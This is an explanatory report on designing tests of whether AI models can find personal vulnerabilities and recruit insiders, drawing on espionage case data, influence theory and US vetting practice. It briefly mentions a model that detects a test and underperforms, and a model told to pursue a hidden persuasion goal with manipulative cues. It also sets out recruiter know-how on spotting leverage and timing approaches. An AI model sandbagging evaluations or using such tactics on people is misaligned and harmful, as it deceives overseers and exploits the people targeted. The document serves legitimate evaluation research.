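# Testing whether AI can find and exploit personal vulnerabilities to recruit insiders

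## What is insider recruitment, and what would a test of AI measure?

Insider recruitment means getting a person who works inside an organisation to misuse their access for someone outside it. Intelligence services recruit officials and engineers to obtain secrets, and criminal groups recruit employees to commit fraud or steal designs. A recruiter often looks for a vulnerability, meaning a need, grievance, loyalty, habit or secret that makes a person easier to influence. Recruiters can find some of this information in open data, which anyone can lawfully find or buy, such as posts, public records and data brokers' files. They can find more in breached data, the personal information that thieves have stolen from an organisation and leaked, sold or kept.

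Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can read such material quickly and talk with the person it describes. It is unclear whether they do either well enough to recruit anyone, and confident opinions are a poor guide. *The Digital Case Officer*, a report by the US think tank SCSP, credits AI with building rapport and trust over long conversations, but also lists trust-building among the things that algorithms cannot replicate. Measurement could help settle which is true.

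### Insiders, witting and unwitting

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's information, systems or premises. The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) used to define an insider more narrowly, as someone who exploits legitimate access or intends to. Since May 2023 it has applied the word to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. It reserves "insider threat" for people who intend to cause harm or are likely to. The NPSA made the change because people can cause harm without meaning to, and because the old definition did not clearly separate the workforce as a whole from the few who turn against the organisation. The broader definition suits a test of AI because a recruiter's target starts out as an ordinary employee who has done nothing wrong.

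Recruitment means getting an insider to misuse their access for someone else, knowingly or not. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from CISA, the US cyber and infrastructure security agency, defines insider threat as the threat that an insider will do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". Its category for recruits, "collusive threats", covers insiders who work with an outsider, often a cybercriminal who has recruited them. But CISA classes collusion as malicious, so the category excludes an employee who passes on a document because a stranger has deceived her, and a test that counted only knowing betrayal would exclude her too.

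### The recruitment cycle

Intelligence officers divide the work into stages. Burkett, in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, an article of 2013 in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists six: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, handling, and finally passing the source to another officer or ending the relationship. (In that literature an "agent" is the recruited person. It has nothing to do with AI agents.)

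Take an invented engineer, Marta, who designs control software at a firm that supplies power companies. Someone outside wants the designs.

During spotting, the recruiter looks for people who have access to the designs and finds Marta's name in a conference programme. Assessing means checking whether she really has that access and what might motivate her. An old court record shows a debt, and a recent post shows anger about a cancelled project. During development, the recruiter, or someone working for the recruiter, gets to know her and continues the assessment, learning that she paid off the debt years ago and that her anger is real. At the recruitment stage, the recruiter asks her for something she should not hand over. She may agree or refuse, and she may tell her firm's security office. If she agrees, handling begins, with further requests and meetings, until the recruiter passes her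 to a colleague or drops her.

Marta would be a recruited insider even if she went through all of this believing that her new acquaintance was a market researcher. Other insiders skip the early stages by volunteering, as the CIA officer Aldrich Ames did when he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985. A test of AI recruitment has little bearing on people like him.

### Six tasks a tester can score

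A model might do one part of the recruitment cycle well and another badly, so a single score for "recruitment" would be hard to interpret. The cycle consists of six tasks.

| Task | In Marta's case | What a tester could score |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the person | Match the name in the programme to the right Marta | Share of correct matches |
| Find facts about them | Turn up the court record and the post | Facts found, missed and made up |
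| Judge which facts amount to leverage | See that the debt is stale and the grievance live | Agreement with a known answer |
| Win trust | Become someone she confides in | Whether volunteers keep talking and what they disclose |
| Obtain a harmful act | Get the design document | Whether volunteers perform a harmless stand-in for the act |
| Avoid being reported | She does not go to the security office | Share of volunteers who flag the contact |

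Testers can score the first three tasks using invented people, without contacting anyone. The last three depend on how someone responds, so testers need volunteers or simulated people.

The third task is easy to confuse with the second. A debt is a fact about Marta, but it is a vulnerability only if it weighs on her, and it becomes leverage only when a recruiter knows about it and can use it to induce or threaten her. If a model returns forty true facts about her and puts the paid-off debt at the top, it has searched well but misjudged which facts matter, and testers who count facts will overrate it.

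A test should score reporting separately from compliance because people in sensitive jobs often have to report suspicious approaches. CDSE's *Online Elicitation & Recruitment*, a US counterintelligence notice, includes the line "It's your duty to report it!" Suppose a model approaches twenty volunteers in an experiment. One does what it asks, and four tell the organisers that something seems off. Measuring only compliance would give a 5% success rate, but in a real firm, the first of those four reports might have ended the operation before that one person complied.

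### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

The fourth and fifth tasks involve influence, and researchers distinguish several kinds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines persuasion broadly as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion uses facts, reasons and evidence, and leaves the person free to weigh them. Harmful manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or inventing a deadline. The study treats deception as the kind of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Coercion, such as blackmail, is a separate category because it forcibly narrows a person's choices.

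Marta's recruiter could use any of them. Openly offering her money for the designs is persuasion, and it may be entirely honest. Feeding her resentment until she stops thinking about the consequences is manipulation. Posing as a market researcher is deception, and threatening to expose a secret is coercion. The choice depends on the person and on how long the arrangement has to last. Burkett writes that people coerced into espionage rarely make good sources, because they tend to be angry and resentful and do just enough to avoid punishment. CIA training discourages the method. These drawbacks may not matter to a recruiter who needs only one password from one employee.

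These boundaries determine what a test leaves out. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by the process of influence, so an honest bribe isn't manipulation, however much damage it causes. Blackmail counts as coercion, which they set aside. Bribery and blackmail are both old ways of recruiting insiders. A model could get a reassuring score on harmful manipulation, for which Google DeepMind (2026) has an exploratory warning threshold, without anyone having checked whether it would write a competent bribe or threat.

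"Deception" has a second meaning in AI safety. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the European Union's voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, it covers any model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. The code's example is a model that detects a test and underperforms. A tester therefore has to consider whether the model is deceiving the tester as well as Marta.

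### Capability, propensity, efficacy and uplift

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get it to. Propensity is how often it does something in given conditions, including when no one has told it to. Efficacy is how much an attempt to influence people changes what they believe or do.

The DeepMind study shows that a model's propensity to use manipulative cues can rise without a clear rise in its efficacy at changing beliefs or behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues had volunteers discuss public policy with a model that had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. For some volunteers, they told the model to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt. For others, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A second language model found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies under the explicit instructions and 8.8% without them. Both versions changed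 more beliefs and won more petition signatures than static information cards did, but the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. Counting manipulative sentences is therefore a poor way to tell whether the model persuaded someone. A changed mind doesn't show manipulation either, since the study's measure of efficacy counts every change of belief or behaviour, including those that a fair argument produced.

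Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. Unlike efficacy, it concerns the recruiter rather than the target. If novices with a search engine find four of ten facts planted in a set of fictional records, and similar novices who also have a model find seven, the uplift is three facts. Experienced investigators might find eight with or without the model, and only save time. Interpreting an uplift figure therefore requires knowing who the users were and what tools the comparison group had. When a model works alone, there is no user to uplift, so the natural comparison is with a human professional doing the same job.

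All of these numbers depend on which version of the model the testers had. Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests and often add filters on top. If a model refuses 95 of 100 requests to profile a fictional employee and does the other five perfectly, its score with safeguards is 5%, but its capability may be close to 100%. The low score reflects what a casual user would get and can understate what a determined user could get by tricking the model into complying, retraining it, or stealing a copy. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* therefore provides for evaluators to have access to the version with the fewest safety measures. Evaluators must also try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities (called elicitation) as the relevant misusers would. Tests with the safeguards on, including under deliberate attack, are still necessary because only they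 show how well the safeguards work.

### Right answers and rare cases

To score a model's findings, testers need ground truth, meaning the known correct answers. Suppose they write a fictional life for Marta that contains ten vulnerabilities, and the model names eight, six of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is six out of eight, or 75%. Its recall, the share of all the vulnerabilities that it found, is six out of ten, or 60%. Either figure alone can be misleading, because a model can raise its recall by naming every possible vulnerability and its precision by naming only the likeliest one.

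Precision is much lower when a model has to pick people out of a large group, because few of them would agree to be recruited. The share who would agree is the base rate. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, five of whom would betray it if asked, a base rate of 0.5%. A model finds four of the five, a recall of 80%, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 995, or about 50 people. Only four of the 54 people it flagged would betray the firm, so its precision is about 7%.

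Suppose the same model, with the same error rates, is tested on 100 people who would agree and 100 who would not. It flags 80 of the first group and five of the second, so its precision is 94%. Test sets tend to be balanced like this because balanced samples are easier to build and analyse. A reader who applies the 94% to a real workforce will overestimate the model's precision by a factor of more than ten.

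The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detectors, notes that such figures depend not only on accuracy and the base rate but also on the threshold at which the tester calls a result positive. With a lower threshold, the model might catch the fifth employee but raise another hundred false alarms. How much false alarms matter depends on who is using the list. An employer who acts on it will wrong dozens of innocent people. A recruiter may tolerate a poor list if each approach takes little time and money, as it could with AI, but every approach to the wrong person is another chance for someone to report it.

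### Why the evidence comes in pieces

The most direct test would be to let a model try to recruit real insiders and count how many it recruited, but nobody can responsibly run it. Historical records don't contain the missing numbers either, because recruitment is rare and secret. *Clearance Holders*, advice for Americans who hold security clearances, describes recruiters narrowing a large number of contacts to one or two who may be susceptible. Public records include spies who were caught, but mostly omit those who weren't and the people who turned a recruiter down. Without those groups, nobody can work out a base rate or tell which traits distinguish recruits from colleagues with the same debts and grudges.

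In experiments, by contrast, researchers can see everything that happens, but what happens has to be harmless. Akbulut and colleagues state that inducing real harm in a study of human subjects is indefensible, so they invented the charities, investment funds and food supplements in theirs and told the participants afterwards. A volunteer who gives up part of a three-dollar bonus risks far less than an engineer who hands over design files. This difference bears on external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the test. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, developers can support a claim of external validity by documenting how the test setting differs from the real one.

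The remaining evidence is partial. Espionage cases and vetting records (from checks on whether to trust someone with sensitive access) help show which vulnerabilities matter. Profiling experiments cover fact-finding, and studies of persuasion and phishing cover trust and compliance, usually with strangers and low stakes. Reports of misuse show what criminals and spies have tried, but rarely include how often they failed.

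The tasks affect each other, so multiplying their separate success rates doesn't give a reliable overall rate. Six tasks at 80% each would give about 26%, but only if success at one task didn't affect success at the next. In practice, a profile of the wrong Marta ruins every later task, while a patient conversation can make up for a thin profile, as it did when the recruiter learned that Marta's debt was gone.

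## Why have people become spies?

Since the late 1980s, the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), an office of the US Department of Defense, has kept a database of Americans who spied against their own country. The department founded PERSEREC after the 1985 arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had been spying for 20 years. Its researchers work mostly from newspapers, biographies and published case histories, and have written four public reports.

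*Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) covered 117 people and compared them by trait, for instance civilians with soldiers. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covered 150. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covered 173 and shifted the focus from traits to change over time. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) covered 209. PERSEREC's *Selected Reports*, a list that runs to September 2024, includes no later study in the series, so the figures stop in 2015, before anyone could have used a large language model to recruit a spy.

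### Who counts as a spy

Herbig includes people convicted of committing, attempting or conspiring to commit espionage, and people who admitted that they intended to commit it. She also includes people who killed themselves before their trial or sentencing was over, and people who were never prosecuted despite clear evidence, because they defected, died, received immunity or left their jobs under an arrangement with the authorities. People who pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, such as mishandling classified papers, count too. She includes people charged as unregistered agents of a foreign power if there is evidence that they collected information and passed it on or meant to.

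She groups the 209 by when they began spying rather than when they were arrested. Sixty-eight began between 1947 and 1979, 74 in the 1980s, and 67 between 1990 and 2015. The authorities stopped 54 of them before they had passed anything on.

The mix of offences also changed. About 95% of the people who began before 1990 committed classic espionage, which means giving a foreign government controlled national security information, compared with 78% of those who began later. The rest of the later group leaked to the press, broke export controls, stole trade secrets or worked as unregistered agents. Some of the apparent changes in why people spy are therefore changes in which offences the database covers.

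### Volunteers and recruits

Herbig could establish how 207 of the 209 started. Of these, 120 (58%) volunteered and 87 (42%) were recruited. Volunteers made up about half of those who began before 1980, 64% of those who began in the 1980s, and 59% of those who began later.

Of the 87 recruits in these figures, foreign intelligence services recruited 57, friends recruited 22, and relatives recruited eight. Foreign services recruited only 28% of all the people whose start in spying is known, and 24% (16 of 66) of those who began after 1989. An AI model doing a professional recruiter's work would correspond to these foreign-service cases.

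Among insiders more generally, outside recruitment seems rarer still. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) counts 157 malicious insiders (14.0%) whom outsiders had recruited or induced. It also counts 238 (21.3%) who colluded with at least one outsider, so the outsider did not always start the collusion. The gap between 14% and 28% is unsurprising, because a spy needs someone to pass information to, while an employee can steal money alone, and foreign governments employ people to recruit spies.

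The main British source is the Insider Data Collection Study, published in 2013 by the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), the NPSA's predecessor. NPSA's *Personnel Security*, an infographic for employers, draws on it to warn about employees who joined with no malicious intent but whose loyalties later changed. In the American cases, too, people usually already had their access when they turned. But a change of loyalty after hiring doesn't show whether an insider was recruited or self-initiated, because it can begin with a recruiter or with a grievance that nobody else knows about.

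### What moved them

Herbig assigns each person a main motive, which is either their only motive or the strongest of several. She also counts every motive a person had, however minor. The first number in the table is how many people had the motive as their main one, and the second is how many had it at all.

| Motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
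|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 / 41 | 47 / 58 | 25 / 37 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 / 17 | 13 / 18 | 24 / 30 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 / 17 | 5 / 22 | 10 / 20 |
| Ingratiation | 5 / 6 | 7 / 12 | 7 / 22 |
| Coercion | 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| Thrills | 1 / 10 | 1 / 10 | 0 / 5 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 / 2 | 1 / 7 | 1 / 18 |

Divided loyalties means putting another country or cause before the United States. Disgruntlement is resentment or disappointment, usually about treatment at work. Ingratiation is the wish to win or keep the favour of someone such as a lover, relative or handler. Recognition includes the private satisfaction of acting as an expert for someone important.

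Money was the main motive for 102 of the 209 people (49%). That share peaked at 63% in the 1980s, when many young enlisted men tried to sell secrets and usually failed, and then fell to 37%, just above divided loyalties at 35%. But of the 50 people in the latest group whose payments are known, 34 received nothing.

Money was a motive for 37 of the 67 people in the 2017 report's latest group, or 55%. The summary at the front of the report puts this at 28%, but that is money's share of all the motives counted (37 of 134), and most people had more than one. Burkett, citing Herbig's 2008 report, says the percentage motivated by money rose from 47% before 1980 to 74% in the 1980s, while the 2017 report gives 44% and 63%. The older percentages probably leave out everyone with mixed motives, because they are close to the 45% and 76% in the 2017 data for people with only one motive.

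Of the 68 spies who began before 1980, 44 had a single motive, compared with only 22 of the 67 who began after 1989. Spies may have come to have more mixed motives, but it is at least as likely that journalists and courts published more about the later ones, which gave the coders more motives to record. Either way, a test that treated one motive as the correct answer for each case would misdescribe two-thirds of the later spies.

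Herbig suggests that the rise in divided loyalties may have occurred because travel and the internet help people keep up foreign ties, and because more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs. She also points to the wider range of offences in the database, which would raise the figure even if the motives of ordinary spies had stayed the same. Foreign birth is not a reliable sign of this motive, since 13 of the 30 people with divided loyalties in the latest group were born in the United States.

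Few spies in any period acted mainly to please somebody or to gain recognition. But in the latest group, a third were motivated at least partly by a wish to please somebody, up from 9% before 1980, and 27% by a wish for recognition, up from 3%. Many of them described what they had done as helping. Donald Keyser, a State Department official, thought he was helping his lover with her graduate research, but she turned out to be an intelligence officer.

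### How rare was blackmail?

Coercion was the main motive for five of the 209 people, and all five began spying before 1980. It played some part for six more, bringing the total to 11, or 5%.

Herbig attributes the decline to the loss of two threats. Until the Iron Curtain fell in 1989, communist governments could threaten the relatives of people who had left Eastern Europe. Recruiters could also threaten to expose someone as homosexual, but this threat weakened as the law and public attitudes changed. This accounts for the decline since the 1970s, but it leaves open whether other secrets would work as well. Herbig thinks that terrorist networks might one day coerce people with threats of violence.

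A spy on trial has every reason to claim that someone forced him, because it makes him look less guilty, so the coders are unlikely to have missed many who said so. But the database would not include a person who received a threat and went straight to the security office. The low figure therefore supports the view that blackmail produced few known American spies, though it doesn't show how often recruiters tried it.

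### Crises before the offence

For some of the 209 people, published accounts mention a personal crisis or other major life change in the six months before the spying began. Trouble with debt was by far the most common, affecting 68 people (33%). Marital problems were reported for 20 people (10%) and new affairs for 20 (10%), while 19 people had separated or divorced and 11 had just become engaged or married.

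Herbig separates these slow-building problems from triggers, the events that seem to have prompted someone to act. She takes the idea from Thompson, a researcher who interviewed convicted spies. His example is a person who is just about coping with a divorce until one more lawyer's bill arrives. The database records an immediate financial crisis as a trigger for 16 people, a conflict at work or at home for 16, a separation for five, and a threat to themselves or their family for two. That is at most 39 people, so at least four out of five have no recorded trigger.

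All these numbers are minimums, because a blank may only mean that no reporter asked. There is also no comparison group of colleagues who never spied. Suppose that debt was three times as common among spies as among those colleagues, 33% against 11%, and that one employee in 10,000 becomes a spy. Picking someone in debt would raise a recruiter's chance of finding a person who becomes a spy from one in 10,000 to about three in 10,000.

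### MICE and RASCLS

CIA officers have long summed up the reasons for spying as MICE: money, ideology, compromise and ego. Compromise means blackmail or some other hold over a person. Ego includes the wish for revenge, as when an officer is passed over for promotion. The CIA's wartime predecessor put less emphasis on money. Its guidance to officers, which Burkett reproduces, ends with a warning in capitals not to try to buy people.

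Burkett argues that officers should stop using MICE because it trains them to look for weaknesses and control people through them. An officer may then treat a committed source as hired help and lose the source's goodwill. Burkett also thinks MICE explains too little. For example, a debt may explain why someone first sells secrets, but it is unlikely to explain why they keep selling them for ten years.

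He proposes to replace it with RASCLS, six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on influence. People tend to return favours (reciprocation) and defer to those who seem to have standing (authority). They value things more when those things may soon be gone (scarcity). Once they have taken a small step, they prefer to keep acting consistently with it (commitment and consistency). They agree more readily with people they like, especially people who resemble them (liking), and when unsure what to do, they look at what others are doing (social proof).

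Burkett illustrates commitment with the case of American airmen whom the Chinese held prisoner during the Korean War. Their interrogators got them to admit that life in the United States was imperfect, then had them write this down, expand on it and defend it. Some eventually confessed on film to war crimes that had never happened, and some believed their own confessions for a time.

MICE sorts the reasons a person might have for spying, and RASCLS describes how someone else can persuade that person to do it. RASCLS therefore doesn't replace MICE, and an account of an actual recruitment needs both. For example, a man who wants money (MICE) still has to come to trust the stranger who offers it (RASCLS).

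Neither has been properly tested on spies. The PERSEREC figures allow a rough check of MICE. If disgruntlement, thrills and recognition all count as ego, MICE covers the main motives of 190 of the 209 people. The other 19 spied chiefly to please someone, a motive MICE leaves out. But a good fit after the event is weak evidence, because four such broad categories would also fit millions of people who have never betrayed anyone. Testing MICE properly would require using it to predict who will agree to spy and then counting the errors.

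The experiments that support RASCLS were on subjects other than espionage. Burkett cites Cialdini's finding that people more often accept a modest request if they have first heard a more demanding one. He reports no trial with intelligence sources, and committing treason is very different from granting a small favour. The case files do contain evidence that the bond between spy and handler can be strong. Herbig quotes letters that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, left for his handlers at a drop site. In one he complained of their silence and begged, "Please, at least say goodbye." That letter is hard to explain using MICE, but it fits liking and commitment rather well.

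### What could an outsider have seen?

A recruiter has to judge someone before the betrayal, without the hindsight that shapes published accounts. Three cases show how different a person can look before and after.

Aldrich Ames was in debt, and according to Burkett his stated aim in 1985 was to avoid bankruptcy by selling information about suspected double agents for $50,000. Debts often appear in credit files and court records, so an outsider with access to those might have noticed that he was short of money. The best-known warning signs appeared only after he had started spying, so they would not have helped anyone looking for potential spies. On a salary of less than $70,000, he paid more than $500,000 in cash for a house and drove a $40,000 Jaguar to work.

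After his arrest, Ames explained in an interview, which Herbig quotes, why he had wanted the money: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure." Charney, a psychiatrist who interviewed three other spies, also concluded that an intolerable sense of failure often underlies the wish for money. That may be right, but it relies on what men in prison said about themselves, and no search of public records in 1985 would have revealed it.

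Ames's case also shows that influence can matter after someone has volunteered. He had planned a single sale. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief at the embassy, told him that his safety was the KGB's only concern and asked whom it should protect him from. Ames then wrote down the names of virtually every CIA source in the Soviet Union, according to Cherkashin's account, which Burkett quotes. That conversation may have done more damage than Ames's original offer.

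Most of the usual signs would have suggested that Ana Montes was a poor prospect for recruitment. She was a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, and spied for Cuba for more than 16 years. Burkett notes that she drew no salary except her official one, so she had no sudden wealth to explain. She also had no stalled career to resent, because her employers gave her awards for exceptional analysis and promoted her to the top grade of the ordinary civil service pay scale.

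At her sentencing in 2002 she called US policy towards Cuba cruel and unfair, and said she had felt morally obliged to help the island defend itself. If she had voiced such opinions to friends or in print, an outsider could have learned of them. But plenty of Americans object to their government's Cuba policy and would never spy. Her opinion would have made her one of many possible recruits, and little in her public record would have singled her out.

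Gregg Bergersen's case is closer to what an AI recruiter would attempt, because someone set out to recruit him. He was a weapons analyst at the Pentagon agency that oversees sales of military equipment to other countries. In 2006 he met Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana furniture importer who was working for a contact in Chinese intelligence. As Herbig tells it, Bergersen was thinking of retiring and hoped for a lucrative consulting job. Kuo let Bergersen believe that he was setting up a defence consultancy in Taiwan and would need partners. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas and covered his gambling. He also told Bergersen that the information he passed on was going to Taiwan, when it was going to China.

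An outsider could have found Bergersen's job title and perhaps guessed from his age that he might retire soon. Kuo could also use Bergersen's gambling and his hopes for a second career, because he spent time with him. Herbig ranks money first among Bergersen's motives, followed by the wish to please a generous friend and the boost he expected to his career. Bergersen denied that it was about money and blamed drink and gambling. In a video that the FBI secretly shot in a rental car, he worries aloud about going to jail. He knew he was breaking the law but was deceived about the customer, so a tester who sorts insiders into witting and unwitting would have trouble placing him.

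### The people missing from the record

Spies who were never caught probably differ from the 209 on record. Volunteers often start by contacting a foreign embassy, and Herbig notes that the FBI is widely known to watch the embassies they are likely to choose. Other volunteers have tried to sell documents to an undercover agent. Someone carefully recruited and trained in discretion by a professional service avoids some of these dangers. If so, volunteers make up a larger share of the 209 than of all spies, though nobody can say how much larger. Recruits can be caught in other ways, such as when a defector names them or the FBI comes across their handler. The FBI got to Bergersen after finding the name of his handler, Kuo, in the address book of another man under investigation.

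The delay before spies are discovered also distorts the figures. Herbig finds it heartening that only 18% of the people who began after 1989 spied for five years or more, against 37% of those who began before 1980. But the data end in 2015, so they omit anyone who began in 2005 and was still spying then, and anyone they include who began in 2012 spied for at most three years. Recent spies' careers will look short in any such database until the longer ones are discovered, so part of the improvement may not be real.

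Prosecutors shape the record too. Since 2001 they have charged twice as many people with acting as foreign agents as in any earlier decade. Herbig attributes this partly to the espionage laws' stricter requirements for proving intent. The database includes only American citizens, so it omits Kuo's courier, a Chinese national, and the foreigners the CIA has recruited. Burkett expects those foreigners' motives to involve family, tribe and religion more than MICE allows.

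Several coders judged the spies' motives over the years, using a codebook and relying mainly on press reports and books. Herbig calls the ranking of motives subjective and warns that spies who have been caught tend to view their past intentions generously. Hindsight also distorts the record of personal crises, because reporters look for divorces and debts once someone turns out to be a spy, but don't look for them among his law-abiding colleagues.

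### If most volunteered and few were blackmailed

Most spies volunteered without being recruited, but that reflects how much work recruiting took. Burkett describes officers spending many hours on paperwork and preparation for each hour on the street, so a service could pursue only a few people at once. If a model could make approaches with little human labor, the number of recruits might rise while the number of volunteers stayed the same. The past ratio of volunteers to recruits therefore doesn't show that AI recruitment is a minor worry. Testers can at least measure how much an approach by a model costs, how many approaches it takes to get one person to comply, and how many it takes before one person reports it.

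A model may struggle to gain a potential recruit's trust. Thirty of the 87 recruits were brought in by a friend or relative they already trusted, and Kuo won Bergersen over in person. A model would usually start as a stranger and have to build that trust. It is unclear whether it could do so in writing, and brief experiments are unlikely to settle the question. Hanssen's letters suggest that people can express a strong attachment in writing, but he had been spying for years when he wrote them.

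Blackmail is rare in the known American spy cases, so testers should look for more than a model's ability to dig up shameful secrets. Debt, thwarted ambition, loyalty to a cause and the wish to be useful to someone are much more common, and a test that left them out would miss most of the ways people have become spies. Testers should still include coercion, which may suit criminals better than it suited intelligence services.

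A model may differ most from a human recruiter in its timing. The crises in Herbig's data fall within six months of the first offence, and an officer who meets a target twice a year could easily miss one. A model that scanned someone's public posts every day might detect within hours that their marriage had ended or that a promotion had gone to somebody else. To test this, testers need fictional people whose lives change during the test, and a score for how soon the model detects the changes and how often it raises a false alarm.

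## Can vetting criteria predict who will betray trust?

Recruiters look for debts, foreign ties and secrets, and so do employers trying to keep recruiters out. Trained officials vet people against written criteria every day. If those criteria predicted betrayal, testers could use them to grade a model's judgments about leverage.

### Thirteen guidelines and one judgment

US agencies use the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) to decide who may see classified information. The Director of National Intelligence, as Security Executive Agent, signed them in December 2016 as Security Executive Agent Directive 4. They replaced guidelines that, according to the Department of Energy, dated from 1997, and they appear to still be in force.

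The thirteen guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities, and the use of information technology. Each explains why its subject matters, then lists conditions that may disqualify a person and conditions that may mitigate the concern. For example, being unable to pay debts may disqualify someone, but the concern weakens if a lost job, a medical emergency or a divorce caused the problem and the person acted responsibly, or if they are keeping to a repayment plan. Unexplained wealth also counts against people because it may come from crime, including espionage.

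An official called an adjudicator then weighs everything reliable that is known about the person, good and bad, past and present, an approach called the "whole-person concept". The adjudicator considers nine factors, including how serious and how recent the conduct was, how old the person was, whether they have changed, and whether anyone could use the matter to pressure or exploit them. The adjudicator has no formula to apply and has to reach "an overall common sense judgment" on whether the person is an acceptable security risk, resolving any doubt in favour of national security. One serious matter or a pattern of smaller ones can be enough for a refusal.

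Only some of the guidelines are about leverage. The foreign influence guideline covers relatives and business interests abroad that someone could use to pressure a person or win them over. The personal conduct guideline includes activities that would damage a person's standing if they became known. The alcohol guideline is instead about reliability, because people who drink too much may use poor judgment even if no recruiter approaches them.

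The mitigating conditions may be more useful to a tester than the concerns, because several describe how leverage ends. One applies when sexual behaviour "no longer serves as a basis for coercion", and another when a person has taken steps to reduce their vulnerability to exploitation. For example, if an employee has told her husband and her security officer about an affair, a blackmailer has little left to threaten her with.

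### From periodic to continuous vetting

The US government used to wait several years between investigations of people with clearances, so it could miss new debts or arrests. That was a serious gap because, as *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) points out, most known insiders turn against their organisation after joining it. Continuous vetting fills the gap with automated record checks, information from the person's own agency, and further investigation at set times or after particular events.

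The change is well advanced but incomplete. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most government background investigations, stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. By then 78% of the workforce was in continuous vetting, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform. *Federal Workforce* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, relays that the council had already enrolled everyone in national security posts. The council plans to add the last low-risk jobs by September 2028.

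Smith (2026) reports in *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* that a questionnaire update every five years has replaced reinvestigation for defence contractors. In April 2026 DCSA also began enrolling contractors' staff in Rap Back, an FBI service that sends an alert when police arrest someone whose fingerprints are on file.

The Performance Accountability Council rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting are late. Closer monitoring also creates work, and the backlog of alerts needing further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that contractors have complained about how DCSA handles alerts and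 want figures on how it resolves them. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that DCSA is trying out AI on what one official calls "little tiny decisions" in background checks, which then go to a human.

The council's evidence that continuous vetting works is a count of the alerts that gave officials new information. Such alerts can tell officials about an arrest sooner, but the count doesn't measure whether alerts predict betrayal. To show that they do, the council would have to follow people with and without alerts for years and count how many in each group betrayed their employer.

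### The critical path

The guidelines sort concerns by subject. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article by Shaw and Sellers in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*, arranges similar concerns in the order they tend to build up. A person starts with predispositions, such as a psychiatric disorder, poor social skills, risky contacts or a history of breaking rules. They then come under stress at home, at work or in their finances. They begin to behave in ways that worry colleagues, and the organisation ignores the behaviour or responds so clumsily that it makes things worse. The risk of a hostile act rises as these four elements accumulate.

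One of their cases is Chelsea Manning, the soldier who gave WikiLeaks a vast number of classified files in 2010. Before enlisting, she had been bullied and had links to hackers. Her stressors included family disruption, lost jobs and problems in the army. Her concerning behaviour included posting a YouTube video of the inside of a secure facility. The army deployed her against psychological advice. After a violent episode and a demotion, it took away her weapon but not her access to classified systems.

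The organisation's response is the most original part of the model, because it makes betrayal depend partly on what the employer does. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose firm dismissed him for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said afterwards that he did it because security staff had humiliated him. A background check at hiring could not have found this motive, because the humiliation had not yet happened.

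The statistical evidence is weaker than the evidence from individual cases. Shaw and Sellers report that 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review, before they contacted a foreign government, and that 92% had one before they handed over secrets. Both figures come from an unpublished 2010 manuscript. They lack a comparison group, and a large majority of loyal employees may also have had a poor review or a quarrel with a colleague at some point. We can infer little from the rise from 78% to 92%, because anyone who had a bad experience before making contact had also had it before handing anything over.

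The figures on alcohol have a similar problem. In a study of 24 convicted spies, 20 had drinking problems. But nine of them drank more while they were spying, so spying may have caused part of the drinking in some cases.

Hindsight makes it easy to fit people to the model. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, had few warning signs in her public record. Shaw and Sellers still find signs of risk in her student year in Madrid and her summers with family in Puerto Rico, and they add that she once walked out of an urgent meeting at the Pentagon. But many loyal officials have also studied abroad and visited family, so such travel is weak evidence of risk.

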